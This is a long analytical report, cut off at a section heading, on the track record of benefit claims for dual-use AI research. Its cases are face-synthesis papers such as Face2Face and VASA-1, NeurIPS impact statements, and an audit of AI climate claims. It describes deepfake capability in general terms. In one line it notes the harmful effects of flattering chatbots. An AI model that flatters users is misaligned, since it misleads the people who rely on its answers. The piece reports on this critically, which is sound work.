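# The track record of benefit claims used to justify risky AI research

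## What a benefit claim is and how it can be checked

Some AI research gives people tools they can use for harm as well as good. The researchers and companies behind such work usually defend it by naming the good it will do, and funders, journals and lawmakers then weigh that good against the risk. This defence rests on a benefit claim, which is a prediction that a line of research will lead to a named good use or effect. Many benefit claims are now old enough to check against what happened.

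Face2Face, software that German and American computer scientists presented in 2016, is a typical case. It transfers the facial expressions of a person in front of a webcam, in real time, to the face of somebody else in an existing video. The software fits a three-dimensional model to both faces, works out how the first person's expression changes, applies the change to the second face, and searches the existing footage for a matching mouth shape. In *Face2Face*, an openly posted version of their 2016 conference paper, Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2020) showed it running on YouTube clips of politicians and actors at about 28 frames a second on a desktop computer. They end by saying they believe it will "pave the way for many new and exciting applications" in virtual and augmented reality, teleconferencing and live dubbing.

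The paper's benefit claim has little detail. It mentions some uses, and the introduction suggests fairly concretely that software could adjust a speaker's face in a video call to match a translator's mouth. The paper doesn't state who would benefit, though this is easy to guess. It also gives no date for the benefit and no estimate of its size, so a reader cannot tell how many people would gain, or how much better off they would be than with subtitles. The paper does not discuss misuse.

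The researchers named more uses when they spoke to a wider public. In *Researchers present facial manipulation software* (2016), an interview with his university, FAU, the lead developer, Justus Thies, added psychological experiments and exercises for stroke patients with mild facial paralysis. He also said that the software could not yet transfer subtle gestures, which such patients would presumably need. FAU's *Demo of Face2Face*, a page for visitors to a live demonstration, lists film post-production, computer games, tracking during surgery and fraud detection. In the Daily Herald's *Q&A*, when a journalist pressed Thies's colleague Matthias Niessner about misuse, he described the aim as helping specific commercial applications.

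Benefit claims reach several audiences. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *It's Time to Do Something*, found the same praise of expected benefits in computing papers, grant applications and company press releases, and complained that peer reviewers too often accept vague claims about benefits. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, add that reviewers, funders and the public will infer a social benefit even where the researchers state none. Regulators also hear benefit claims when a company argues against a restriction. A benefit claim can also make a line of work respectable. In the opinion piece *Five years after Weinstein* (2022), Kim, a Yale computer scientist who used to work at the film studio Pixar, argued that researchers who refine deepfakes (synthetic videos of real people) point to Marvel films to show that their work is neutral. A claim can bring in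 money and standing as soon as it is published, years before anyone could know whether it is true.

### Dual use

Research is dual use when the same result can serve helpful and harmful ends. For example, people can use Face2Face to dub an interview or to forge one. The term had a narrower meaning at first. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful purposes. Export-control officials still use it for goods with both civilian and military uses. Biomedical researchers use it more broadly. *Science and Social Responsibility*, a training case for them, gives the example of work on bacterial resistance, which could lead to new antibiotics or to a biological weapon.

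Researchers who work on language software disagree about how much the term "dual use" should cover. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) restrict it to malicious reuse of things developed without harmful intent. They exclude unintended harms, such as translation software that treats men and women differently, and tools whose main purpose they already consider harmful. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) adopts Hovy and Spruit's broader definition, which includes unintended consequences. The choice affects which harms are counted as risks. When police in the United States arrested Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error, nobody had reused the software maliciously, so the narrower definition would exclude the arrest. Anyone weighing the benefits of facial recognition would surely want to count it, which is a good reason to prefer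 the broader definition.

### The outcome ladder

A promised use can come true to different degrees. We can rank these on an outcome ladder with four rungs: demonstrated, available as a product, widely used, and shown by measurement to do good. The examples below are invented.

| Rung | Invented example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | A laboratory's software guides six volunteers through facial exercises after a stroke. | A working demonstration or a test score |
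| Available as a product | A company sells an app that reads street signs aloud to blind people, and a few hundred have bought it. | A release that outsiders can buy or download |
| Widely used | Most secondary schools in a country mark essays with the same AI tool, and nobody has checked whether pupils write better. | Usage records or surveys |
| Measured to do good | A health service draws 40 clinics by lot, gives them a translation tool, and finds fewer prescribing errors there than in clinics without it. | A trial, or another comparison with people who lack the tool |

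In 2016 Face2Face had only the lowest level of evidence, and many machine learning papers offer nothing higher. Kou and colleagues observe that the field mostly treats a good score on a standard dataset as sufficient support, even for a claim about society. They use the term "claim-reality gap" for the difference between the social benefits that papers claim and what the methods deliver. They name one exception, a long-running conference on innovative applications of AI, which asks for deployed systems with measurable benefits.

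In the lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses a similar sequence of four stages, each with its own measure: methods (benchmarks), products ("uplift studies" of how much a tool helps its users), early adoption (surveys) and later adaptation (economic indicators). His example of a misapplied measure is the bar exam, which an AI system can pass even though lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

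Narayanan puts uplift studies before adoption, and he has a point, because researchers can measure a tool's benefit before it is widely used. For example, a trial in 40 clinics may show that a tool does good when hardly anyone else has it. The benefit is then real but small, and the tool would still have to be widely used to support a claim about society at large.

The more common mistake is to treat wide use as evidence of benefit when the effect hasn't been measured. People take up a tool because it is free, required by their employer or pleasant to use, and none of these reasons guarantees that they end up better off. They may also use it very little. Narayanan compares a survey estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI with an estimate that it was used for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures are early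 and use has grown since, but a reader could have learned almost nothing about the productivity gain from the 40% figure alone.

A tool can also take something away from the people it helps. Hecht and colleagues imagine a device that lets a disabled person do alone what once required a helper. The device would cut costs and reach more people, so its sales figures would look excellent, but some users would lose company they valued and some helpers would lose their jobs.

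### The counterfactual share

Even when a benefit has been measured, the research that was supposed to produce it may have added little. The counterfactual share is the part of the benefit that would not have happened anyway, through a safer approach or other people's work.

Suppose a live-dubbing tool helps 10,000 patients a year talk with a doctor who speaks another language. Without the tool, 6,000 of them would have used a telephone interpreter and managed equally well. Another 3,000 would have used a nearly identical tool from a rival team. The remaining 1,000 would have gone without help, so the counterfactual share is 10%.

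The figure also depends on timing. If the rival team would have needed two more years, the tool makes a difference to 4,000 patients in each of the first two years and to 1,000 in each year after that. Over ten years, that is 16,000 of 100,000 patients, or 16%.

Rivals and safer alternatives affect the risk differently. If a rival would have released the same software anyway, forgers would have had it too, so both the harm and the benefit attributable to the research are smaller. A safer alternative, such as a telephone interpreter, reduces only the benefit, because nobody can use one to fake a politician's speech.

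Much of the public dispute over face synthesis is about this share, though the participants use other terms. Niessner told his interviewer that a government bent on deception could already fake a video, and that Face2Face made the same ability available to everybody. Kim applied the same reasoning to the benefits, arguing that skilled artists can already replace a face in a film, so automation makes films "cheaper, not better". Both arguments rest on the premise that face replacement was already possible for anyone with enough money. Anyone who uses that premise to play down the harm must also play down the benefit to big studios. The remaining harm and benefit come from the lower price. Kim probably undersells this benefit, because a small producer who could never have paid for a team of artists does gain something, though a forger in the same position does too.

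The share can also differ between two uses that a paper names in the same sentence. Thies and colleagues cite an earlier method for matching an actor's mouth to a dubbed soundtrack, and criticise it for running slowly and offline. Their real-time method adds much more to live interpreting than to film dubbing, because a film studio can wait for a computer to finish, while people on a video call need the result immediately.

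A benefit claim needs special suspicion when the benefit is partly a warning about a danger that the research itself has increased. Thies hoped that the publication and its video would make people more aware of manipulated footage, and Kim reports a similar argument from the visual effects company Weta FX. Public awareness is worth having, but the research also makes forgery easier.

### Why checking is hard

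A benefit claim can be too vague to be proved wrong. Almost any virtual reality product that shows a face, for example, would satisfy a promise of "new and exciting applications". A forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton can be checked, because it includes a task, a standard of comparison and a deadline. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than they did within five years. Nine years later, the magazine Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than at the time of the forecast. Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast. The staffing figures count against his advice to stop training radiologists, but they do not settle whether the software reads scans better than radiologists do. Narayanan remarks that the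 continued demand for radiologists does not seem to come from any identified skill at which they beat AI.

Most benefit claims have no deadline, so their defenders can always say the benefit is still to come. Thies, for example, spoke only of "the future" when he described interpreted video calls. A checker can't prove such a claim false, but can record which rung the use had reached by a given date and how many years that took.

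People remember the benefit claims that came true more readily than those that didn't. If five of 100 claims led to products, someone who traces those products back to the papers will find that every promise came true, because the other 95 left no product to trace. Kou and colleagues also suspect that researchers go on citing the promises in older papers to gain authority and funding, even where the benefits never came or the opposite happened.

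Checking a benefit claim also means deciding how much credit the paper deserves. Thies and colleagues list 34 earlier works in their references, use a face model that goes back to 1999, and thank a company for its software for tracking points on a face. If their work leads to a dubbing product, all of these will have contributed, along with engineers who published nothing. If ten papers each claimed the product's whole benefit, together they would claim ten times the benefit that exists. Kou and colleagues concede that it is hard to trace the path from a paper's general claim to a concrete result, but they do not accept this as an excuse for not tracing it.

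Some research produces benefits that nobody promised. Face2Face grew out of medical research in which the Erlangen group studied how patients heal after treatment for a cleft lip and palate, and a reader of those earlier studies would hardly have expected a tool for film dubbing. A count of kept promises misses such gains and so understates the benefits of research. It also misses harms that nobody expected. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that technical progress is easier to foresee than its effects on society. They cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay on the years to 2026 was strikingly accurate about the technology but, as he has conceded, mostly wrong about the social effects. One forecaster is weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, researchers should be fairly good at predicting the lowest rung of the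 ladder and poor at predicting the highest, which benefit claims are usually about.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Three rules limit these difficulties. First, the claim should be quoted from the original document. The Face2Face demonstration page, for example, includes promises about surgery that are not in the conference paper, so a reader who relied on the page would judge the paper by claims it does not contain. Second, the claim should be recorded with its date, because having no product after three years means something different from having none after ten. Third, use and measured effect should be researched and reported separately, so that a large number of users is not counted as a benefit.

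Claims of harm have to pass the same test as claims of benefit. Hecht and colleagues ask peer reviewers to demand a rigorous case for both positive and negative impacts, and compare computing's present habits to a medical literature that reports what a treatment cures but omits its side effects. Their proposal concerns predictions, but it applies equally well to assessing impacts after the fact. A video forged in a laboratory is a harm on the lowest rung, just as a dubbed one is a benefit on the lowest rung, so it would be unfair to count the forgery as damage done while demanding rigorous evidence that the dubbing helps people. Predictions of harm also have a mixed record. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised, while AI companions and the harmful effects of flattering chatbots had surprised most observers.

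Face synthesis, facial recognition and language models suit a comparison under these rules. In all three fields, researchers and companies wrote down specific benefits, critics wrote down specific fears, and enough time has passed for products, police files or usage logs to accumulate. The three are not a random sample, so their success rate cannot be assumed to hold across all AI research. Face synthesis and facial recognition attract investigators because people have been harmed, which probably makes their record look worse than that of AI research in general. Language models attract attention because so many people use them, which probably makes their record look better.

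## Counts of benefit claims and of the evidence cited for them

A single paper such as Face2Face cannot show whether vague benefit claims are common, so researchers have read many papers and company reports. They counted how often the writers name a benefit, and recorded how the writers connect it to the work and what evidence they cite.

### Influential machine learning papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri et al., 2021) studied 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. A team of six read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and sorted the papers by how well they tied the work to a societal need. For 40% of the papers, two readers made this judgement, and they mostly agreed.

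| Treatment of a social need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 68% |
| Stated, with no explanation of how the work would meet it | 17% |
| Stated and somewhat justified | 11% |
| Stated and rigorously justified | 4% |

Only 32 of the 100 papers explicitly claimed a benefit to society, and 17 of those did not explain it. The standard for the top category was also lenient, since a paper qualified if it discussed the need in as much detail as researchers usually give to technical matters, whether or not the readers found the reasoning convincing.

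The 68% is not necessarily a bad sign. Somebody who proves a theorem about optimisation may have no use in mind, and claiming no benefit is better than inventing one. The 17 papers that named a need without elaborating are more of a problem, because they claim a benefit but give no way to test it.

The researchers mostly mentioned real-world use in the introduction and rarely returned to it. They judged their work mainly by performance, which 96% of the papers present as a merit, and 84% present efficiency as one. Birhane and colleagues found no paper with evidence that efficiency had helped people who cannot afford large computers, and researchers mostly used the efficiency gains to build something bigger.

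Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention harm, one mentioned it briefly and one discussed it. The 98 included work on face-swapping, video synthesis and identifying people in images, so it was normal for its time that Face2Face did not mention misuse.

Birhane and colleagues chose famous papers because other researchers imitate them, so the percentages may not hold for the average paper. All the papers also predate a rule that required researchers to write about social effects.

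### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required every paper to include an impact statement, a section on the work's possible effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) quotes the organisers' reason, which was that researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products. The rule resembled the proposal by Hecht and colleagues that peer reviewers should require researchers to address both harmful and beneficial impacts, but was much weaker. The organisers told researchers that no paper would be rejected for a poor statement alone, and that theorists could write that the requirement did not apply.

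*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a random sample of 300 statements. Some covered both good and bad effects. Others described benefits at length and added a short caveat near the end, and some listed only benefits or said the work had no negative effects.

The statements also differed in how specific they were. One team worked through the example of parole decisions. Another said its method had applications in psychophysics and crowdsourcing. Nanayakkara and colleagues observe that researchers who name broad areas like these do not always explain what the work would change there. Some declined to predict anything, saying the effects depend on the application.

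Many of the effects were technical. Efficiency came up in 30% of the statements, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Some researchers connected efficiency to people by arguing that faster training would save energy or let amateurs use a method that only large companies could afford. Others treated speed as a benefit in itself. Someone checking such a claim later could confirm that the software was faster without learning who had gained from it.

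One team in the sample wrote that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology because it improved existing capabilities without adding a radically new one. That may well be true, but the same reasoning implies a smaller counterfactual share of the benefits (the part that would not have happened anyway), as it did for Face2Face.

Nanayakkara and colleagues give counts for topics but not for the balance between good and bad effects. Ashurst and colleagues estimated that balance with software, using all 1,898 statements. They counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. The gap was wider for synonyms of "strength" and "limitation", at 1.3 and 0.6. They call the method crude, and it probably understates the tilt towards benefits. A researcher who writes that a method could be used in hospitals is claiming a benefit, but the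 sentence contains no synonym of "positive". (The commonest word for a field of application was in fact "medical".)

Most researchers put little work into their statements. The average statement was 169 words long, about 10% of papers effectively opted out, and most respondents to a small survey had spent less than two hours on theirs. Statements averaged 166 words in papers on computer vision, the field behind facial recognition and much of face synthesis, and 340 words in papers on language. The language average falls to 223 words without the longest statement, a 4,337-word discussion of misuse, fairness and energy use in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3.

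Ashurst and colleagues suggest several reasons for the tilt. Researchers may prefer to discuss minor risks that do not threaten their own or their employer's interests. Some may also have confused the statement with the "broader impacts" section of a grant application, which is usually meant to advertise benefits.

Even so, the rule seems to have made researchers much more likely to write about harm. Only 2% of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned any harm, while 80% of the 2020 statements contained a synonym of "negative". The two figures come from different samples and methods, and "negative" also has technical uses, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it.

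After one year, the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, saying that researchers wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The 2021 checklist included a question about whether the paper discussed potential negative effects on society, but no matching question about benefits. The newer form asks about positive and negative effects together. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (November 2026) answered yes to this question and pointed to its introduction, its discussion and an impact statement in an appendix.

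Researchers can truthfully answer yes to that question without offering evidence that the benefit is likely. As Ashurst and colleagues expected, the change also makes later counts harder, because researchers may now spread their remarks about society throughout the paper.

### Why nobody answers for a failed claim

Kou and colleagues call the claim-reality gap a "dead zone of accountability", meaning that no procedure exists for questioning researchers when a promised benefit fails to arrive. They use Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person must explain their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The people affected by machine learning research have no such forum. NeurIPS runs an ethics review, and reviewers flagged 3.77% of submissions for it in 2023. But Kou and colleagues say its categories cover concrete harms, such as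 bias and privacy violations, and an empty promise would not obviously fall under any of them.

They give two kinds of reason why this persists. One is what researchers believe about their job. Many think their role is to build models that perform well, and that predictions about society are outside their training. Experienced colleagues know this and disregard the promises as decoration. Kou and colleagues reply that other readers take the promises at face value.

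The other reason is the reward system. Machine learning researchers typically compete on shared datasets and scoring methods, and reviewers know how to judge a higher score. They have no comparable standard for a claim that a method will help farmers. Trying to change this can make work harder to publish. Kou and colleagues cite a group of computer network researchers who framed their work around its use in society. Reviewers repeatedly rejected it as irrelevant or trivial, and the group eventually compromised on how they presented it.

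Kou and colleagues argue against simply deleting the promises because readers would assume a benefit anyway, in a field where researchers gain funding and status for being useful. They are probably right that deletion would not end the hype, but it would still do some good, since researchers could not quote the promises in later grant applications.

Defenders of basic research raise a more serious objection. Scientists often cannot know who will use their results or for what, and they have made many useful discoveries that nobody was looking for. If researchers had to answer for how their results are used, they might avoid the open-ended questions that lead to such discoveries.

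Kou and colleagues reply that outside pressure can improve science. In the 1980s, AIDS activists objected to drug trials that recruited only very similar patients, and researchers later developed a second, more practical kind of trial alongside the conventional one. Kou and colleagues also argue that basic research in machine learning is less detached from its uses than it looks, because military agencies and technology companies fund much of it for their own purposes.

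Neither reply fully answers the objection. A drug trial is already applied research, so the AIDS example tells us little about someone working on the theory of neural networks. And a funder's purpose does not make the outcome any easier to predict. A simpler answer is that if researchers can't foresee how people will use their work, they can't foresee the benefits either, and should not claim them. Researchers who promise no benefits can still raise the objection, but those who promise better medicine in a paper's first paragraph can't then plead uncertainty when somebody asks about misuse.

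Kou and colleagues want machine learning researchers to treat a statement about social benefit like any other claim in a paper and defend it with reasoning and evidence. They do not ask researchers to become social scientists. To make this practical, they suggest collecting existing claims, sorting them into types, and working out what evidence would support each type.

Their case for reform rests on examples, such as the false arrest of Robert Williams, and on other people's studies. They do not measure what share of benefit claims failed, so they have no figure to support their statement that methods "often fail" to deliver.

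### An audit of climate claims

AI is increasing the already large amount of electricity that data centres use. Technology companies often respond that AI will cut emissions elsewhere, and a recent audit examined the evidence for such claims. *AI greenwashing*, a Euronews article (Desmarais, 2026), reported that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has suggested AI could reduce global emissions by up to 5% by 2035.

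In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the energy analyst Joshi (2026) collected 154 written statements that some use of AI would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The eight sources were two chapters of an IEA report, a research article by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, four Microsoft publications and Google's 2025 environmental report. Joshi recorded what kind of AI each statement was about and what evidence it cited. Of the statements, 26% cited published academic work, 29% cited corporate publications, and 8% cited news media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers, while 36% had no citation.

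The groups that published the audit called 74% of the industry's claims "unproven" in the headline of Climate Action Against Disinformation's press release, *Big Tech’s AI Climate Hoax*. That 74% is every claim outside the 26%, and about half of those claims did cite a source, though usually a corporate one. Calling only these claims "unproven" also implies that the other 26% were proven, but a citation to a published paper does not guarantee that the paper supports the claim or that the same saving would occur elsewhere.

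An unproven claim can still be true. For instance, the IEA report states that AI helped the cruise company Carnival cut its fuel use by 5%. Joshi traced this claim to a website with no named authors, which is a poor source for an international agency. Carnival may still have saved the fuel, and its own records could show whether it did. Joshi writes that the results do not imply that AI has no climate benefits, and that many of the examples include measured reductions.

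Google claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, and used the figure in policy recommendations to the European Union in 2025. Joshi traced it to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". An official reading Google's recommendations would have had little reason to suspect that the figure came from such a source.

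Google reported that its Solar API, a tool that estimates how much power a roof could generate, would help its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. According to the footnotes, this figure is the total saving from solar panels installed with the tool's assistance. Many of those households would presumably have bought panels anyway. Academic citations would not have fixed this problem, because the panels and the savings are real, and the doubt is about how much of the saving the software caused.

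Joshi's other main finding is that 150 of the 154 claims describe "traditional" AI, such as software that forecasts wind or reads satellite images. Only four describe consumer generative AI, meaning general-purpose tools like ChatGPT. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft document, and one was about programmers writing code faster. Yet generative AI accounts for most of the expected growth in demand. Joshi cites scenarios for 2030 from the energy company Schneider Electric, in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI.

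If this is right, much of the climate defence of chatbots fails even where the benefits are real. A grid operator can have better wind forecasts without anyone building a chatbot, so the forecasts don't justify the chatbot's emissions. However, the 150-to-4 split partly reflects Joshi's decision to put unclear cases and narrow generative tools, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, in the traditional group. He also coded the claims in September and October 2025, and chatbots have become far more capable since then.

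A larger gap in Joshi's audit is that it leaves out the modelling exercises behind the biggest claims, including the claims by the IEA and by Stern and colleagues that AI could save more emissions than it produces. Joshi still concludes that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis". His count shows that the individual examples often have weak support, which is a good reason to doubt the modelled totals, but he would have had to examine the models' assumptions to reject those totals outright.

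Six environmental organisations, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Friends of the Earth U.S. and Stand.earth, commissioned and published the audit. They have campaigned on these issues for years, and their language reflects that. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026) calls the industry's claims a "hoax", which implies deliberate deceit, but counting citations cannot establish intent. The numbers are easier to trust because Joshi has put his full list of claims online for anyone to recode.

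In a Guardian article, reprinted as e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, a Google spokesperson defended the company's estimates as the product of "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science". Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond. The article also reports that the IEA's claims were split roughly evenly between academic sources, corporate websites and no evidence, whereas most of Google's and Microsoft's had no evidence, a difference the overall percentages don't show.

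### From counting claims to checking them

Counts like these are good evidence of how people make and support benefit claims. A funder can learn from them that unexplained promises are common in introductions, so such a promise is not evidence that the researchers have thought about how their work would be used. Counts can also show whether a rule changes what people write, as the NeurIPS rule apparently did.

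These counts do not measure how often the claims come true. A carefully argued use may never materialise, and a use mentioned in one careless sentence may later help millions of people. The 4% of papers with a rigorous justification should therefore not be read as a success rate, nor Joshi's 74% as a failure rate. Weak support makes a claim less believable, but nobody can tell from the text alone by how much.

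Software can extend these counts to more papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) labelled the values in abstracts automatically, and the researchers hope to extend the method to introductions and full papers. That would help in counting benefit claims, because Birhane and colleagues found most mentions of real-world use in introductions, which a search of abstracts would miss. They also found that keyword searches and simple classifiers overlooked values expressed subtly. Today's language models should do considerably better, but even a perfect count of promised benefits would not show how many were achieved.

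To learn what became of promised benefits, researchers have to choose a set of claims first and then look for results outside the papers. Biomedical researchers have done this for 101 promises from leading journals, and others have traced computer vision papers to patents. In AI, the search can start with products built from face synthesis.

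## Face synthesis: promised uses, products and abuse

Face synthesis software makes video of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Face2Face and other early reenactment programs fit a three-dimensional model to a face and copy another person's expressions onto it. From about 2018, researchers used neural networks for more of the drawing. In one common design, one network generates images while a second learns to distinguish them from real footage, and each improves by competing with the other. Newer systems often use diffusion, in which software adds random noise to real examples and a network learns to recover the originals. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce something new that fits a given photograph or soundtrack. Many general image generators, which can draw almost anything a user describes, also use diffusion, so people can easily credit or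 blame face synthesis for what those generators did.

### What the researchers promised

A year after Face2Face, *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) turned recordings of Barack Obama's voice into video of him speaking. Its network converts sound into the positions of 18 points around the lips. The network receives the sound 200 milliseconds ahead of the positions it predicts, because people often open their mouths before they speak. Other software then builds a matching mouth and blends it into existing footage.

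"Synthesizing Obama: Learning Lip Sync from Audio" (2017) named three groups of uses. Video calls could save bandwidth by sending only sound and generating the picture at the other end. People with impaired hearing could lip-read phone calls. Film-makers and game designers could create digital humans. A University of Washington press release (2017) added conversations with historical figures in virtual reality, and suggested that running the process in reverse might help detect fake videos.

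The paper's introduction, limitations and closing discussion do not mention misuse. In the press release, Seitz said the team had consciously decided against "putting other people's words into someone's mouth", and that nobody could simply turn any voice into an Obama video. This is less reassuring because the researchers also ran the software on a voice impressionist and found that the lip movements still looked reasonable, though somewhat worse. As a useful application, they showed how to shorten a long speech without visible joins, but an editor could use the same feature to change what the speaker meant.

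In *Deep Video Portraits*, Kim, Garrido and colleagues (2018) transferred head position, gaze and blinking as well as mouth movements. They promised uses in film post-production, visual effects, dubbing, virtual reality and telepresence (making a distant person seem present). They also wrote that giving many people such editing tools called for more care in verifying videos, for example through invisible watermarks (signals that software can read). This warning was clearer than any in the Face2Face or Obama papers, but it was only one sentence long. Watermarks also help only if the person making the video uses software that adds them, which a forger has every reason to avoid.

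The Face2Face team's follow-up, *HeadOn* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2018), transferred movements of the upper body as well as the face, in real time. The team expected it to help with film editing and video conferencing, and showed people changing their clothes on a live video stream. They noted in the introduction that reenactment can make somebody who is sitting still appear to talk, but did not treat this as a danger there or in the conclusion.

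They also criticised Face2Face for changing the expression but leaving the head moving as it did in the old footage, which often makes the result look mistimed. They wrote that this "severely restricts the applicability to teleconferencing settings". Two years earlier, several of the same people had promised teleconferencing as one of the uses of Face2Face. Improving on their own work was not improper, but readers of the 2016 paper would have benefited from knowing about this problem.

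Microsoft later made the most ambitious social promises. *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that animates a single photograph to match a voice recording. The software separates a person's appearance from their movements. A diffusion model then generates new movements to suit the sound, and another network draws the frames, at up to 40 a second on one desktop graphics card. The introduction promises better access for people with communication difficulties, interactive AI tutoring, and therapeutic support in healthcare. One of the two sources cited for the accessibility claim is a press release about a company's avatars, and one of the two for tutoring is a collection of speculative futures about ChatGPT.

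Microsoft's researchers held the software back because they were concerned about misuse. Quartz quoted them as saying they had "no plans to release an online demo, API, product" or further technical details until they were certain that people would use the technology responsibly.

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers greatly reduced the amount of material they needed from the person shown.

| Software | Material needed from the person shown |
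|---|---|
| Synthesizing Obama (2017) | About 14 hours of video for the best results |
| Deep Video Portraits (2018) | A few minutes of video |
| HeadOn (2018) | Under 30 seconds of recording with a depth camera, while the person turns on a swivel chair and follows a dot with their eyes |
| VASA-1 (2024) | One photograph |

This progress made the promised uses more practical, since few customers would record themselves for 14 hours. It also meant that more people could become victims. In 2017 the target had to be someone like a president, with hours of good footage online, but by 2024 a school photograph was enough. HeadOn required the target to cooperate by being scanned, which is a fairly strong protection against abuse. Thies and colleagues listed the scan as a drawback and hoped later software would work from ordinary video.

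### How far the promised uses have come

The table places the main promises on the outcome ladder as of late 2026. The evidence consists of demonstrations, product releases and audience figures, none of which shows whether anyone is better off.

| Promised use | Rung reached | Main reason it is not higher |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing with matching lips | Available as a product | Most large-scale AI dubbing changes only the sound |
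| Film post-production and effects | Available as a product | Individual films show that studios use it, but not how widely |
| Video calls that match a speaker's face to a translator | Demonstrated | Call services translate the voice and leave the face alone |
| Telepresence with realistic avatars | Available as a product | It mostly depends on expensive headsets |
| Drawing the picture from sound to save bandwidth | Demonstrated | Ordinary video calls became good enough for most people |
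| Lip-reading a phone call | Demonstrated only in part | The software draws the tongue poorly |
| Tutoring and therapeutic support from a talking face | Limited product test | The test did not offer either as a service |

YouTube's automatic dubbing is widely used, but it replaces only the soundtrack, so the speaker's lips still move in the original language. It covers 27 languages, and the company reported that in December 2025 more than 6 million viewers a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed video. In February 2026, YouTube was still piloting lip-sync, the part of dubbing that needs face synthesis.

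The 6 million viewers are therefore evidence for speech translation. Since so many people watch without matching lips, lip matching may matter less than the researchers supposed. Cinema audiences may care about it more. The Swedish science-fiction film *Watch the Skies* reached American cinemas in 2025 with its actors' mouths altered to fit English dialogue, so visual dubbing has at least become a commercial product.

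Kim and colleagues asked 135 people whether short clips looked real. Participants judged 51% of the new dubbed clips real, compared with 21% of clips made with an earlier visual dubbing method. Across all the tests, they judged synthetic clips real 47% of the time and genuine clips real 80% of the time. The researchers divided 47 by 80 and concluded that they could already fool about 60% of people.

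This tested the realism of five-second clips, most of them only 256 pixels wide. It did not test whether people follow a dubbed film more easily or enjoy it more. The same score would also measure danger, because a dub that nobody can detect is technically very close to a forgery.

The promise about translated video calls has mostly come true without face synthesis. Google Meet and Microsoft Teams offer live speech translation, which lets people understand one another even though the lips don't match. Face synthesis can be credited only with what it adds to a translated voice, which is probably little in a business meeting.

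Realistic avatars have found a clearer role in headsets. Apple's Vision Pro, on sale since 2024, scans its owner's face and shows an animated likeness to others on a call. This is close to the telepresence that researchers described, and it is relatively safe because people animate their own likeness. But the avatar is needed mainly because the headset covers the wearer's face, which an ordinary laptop camera could show directly.

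Video calls that send only sound and generate the video at the other end have made less progress. In 2020, Nvidia announced a related system that sends the positions of points on the face and redraws the rest. The idea makes sense, but it competes with ordinary video compression and faster connections, and callers may reasonably prefer blurry video of a real face to a sharp synthetic version.

The benefit for lip-readers is more doubtful. In the Obama paper, Suwajanakorn and colleagues admit that their software works out the mouth's appearance from the lips alone, which may fail for sounds such as "th" that depend on the tongue. Hearing viewers may not notice the mistake because they have the soundtrack, but it would be a much bigger problem for someone who relies on the mouth to know which word was spoken. Automatic captions also serve the same need without producing a realistic video of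 anyone.

Microsoft followed VASA-1 with a cautious experiment. In October 2025, its *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* announced 40 animated faces for voice conversations with its Copilot assistant. *Microsoft Copilot tests portraits using VASA-1 AI* (Gülen, 2025) reported that VASA-1 powers the faces, though Microsoft's announcement does not name the technology. A limited group of adults in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States could use them to brainstorm, practise for an interview or explore a new topic. Exploring a topic is a little like tutoring, but the age limit excludes schoolchildren, and Microsoft did not offer the faces as therapy.

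As precautions, Microsoft chose the portraits in advance, made them look stylised instead of photorealistic, and limited how long people could talk to them. If users like these portraits, a friendly talking face can be useful without the ability to animate any stranger's photograph convincingly. That ability made VASA-1 both impressive and dangerous, and the product does not offer it. Microsoft may have learned a good deal about natural movement from the research, but the benefit of a friendly talking face does little to justify developing the risky ability.

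### Uses that few researchers promised

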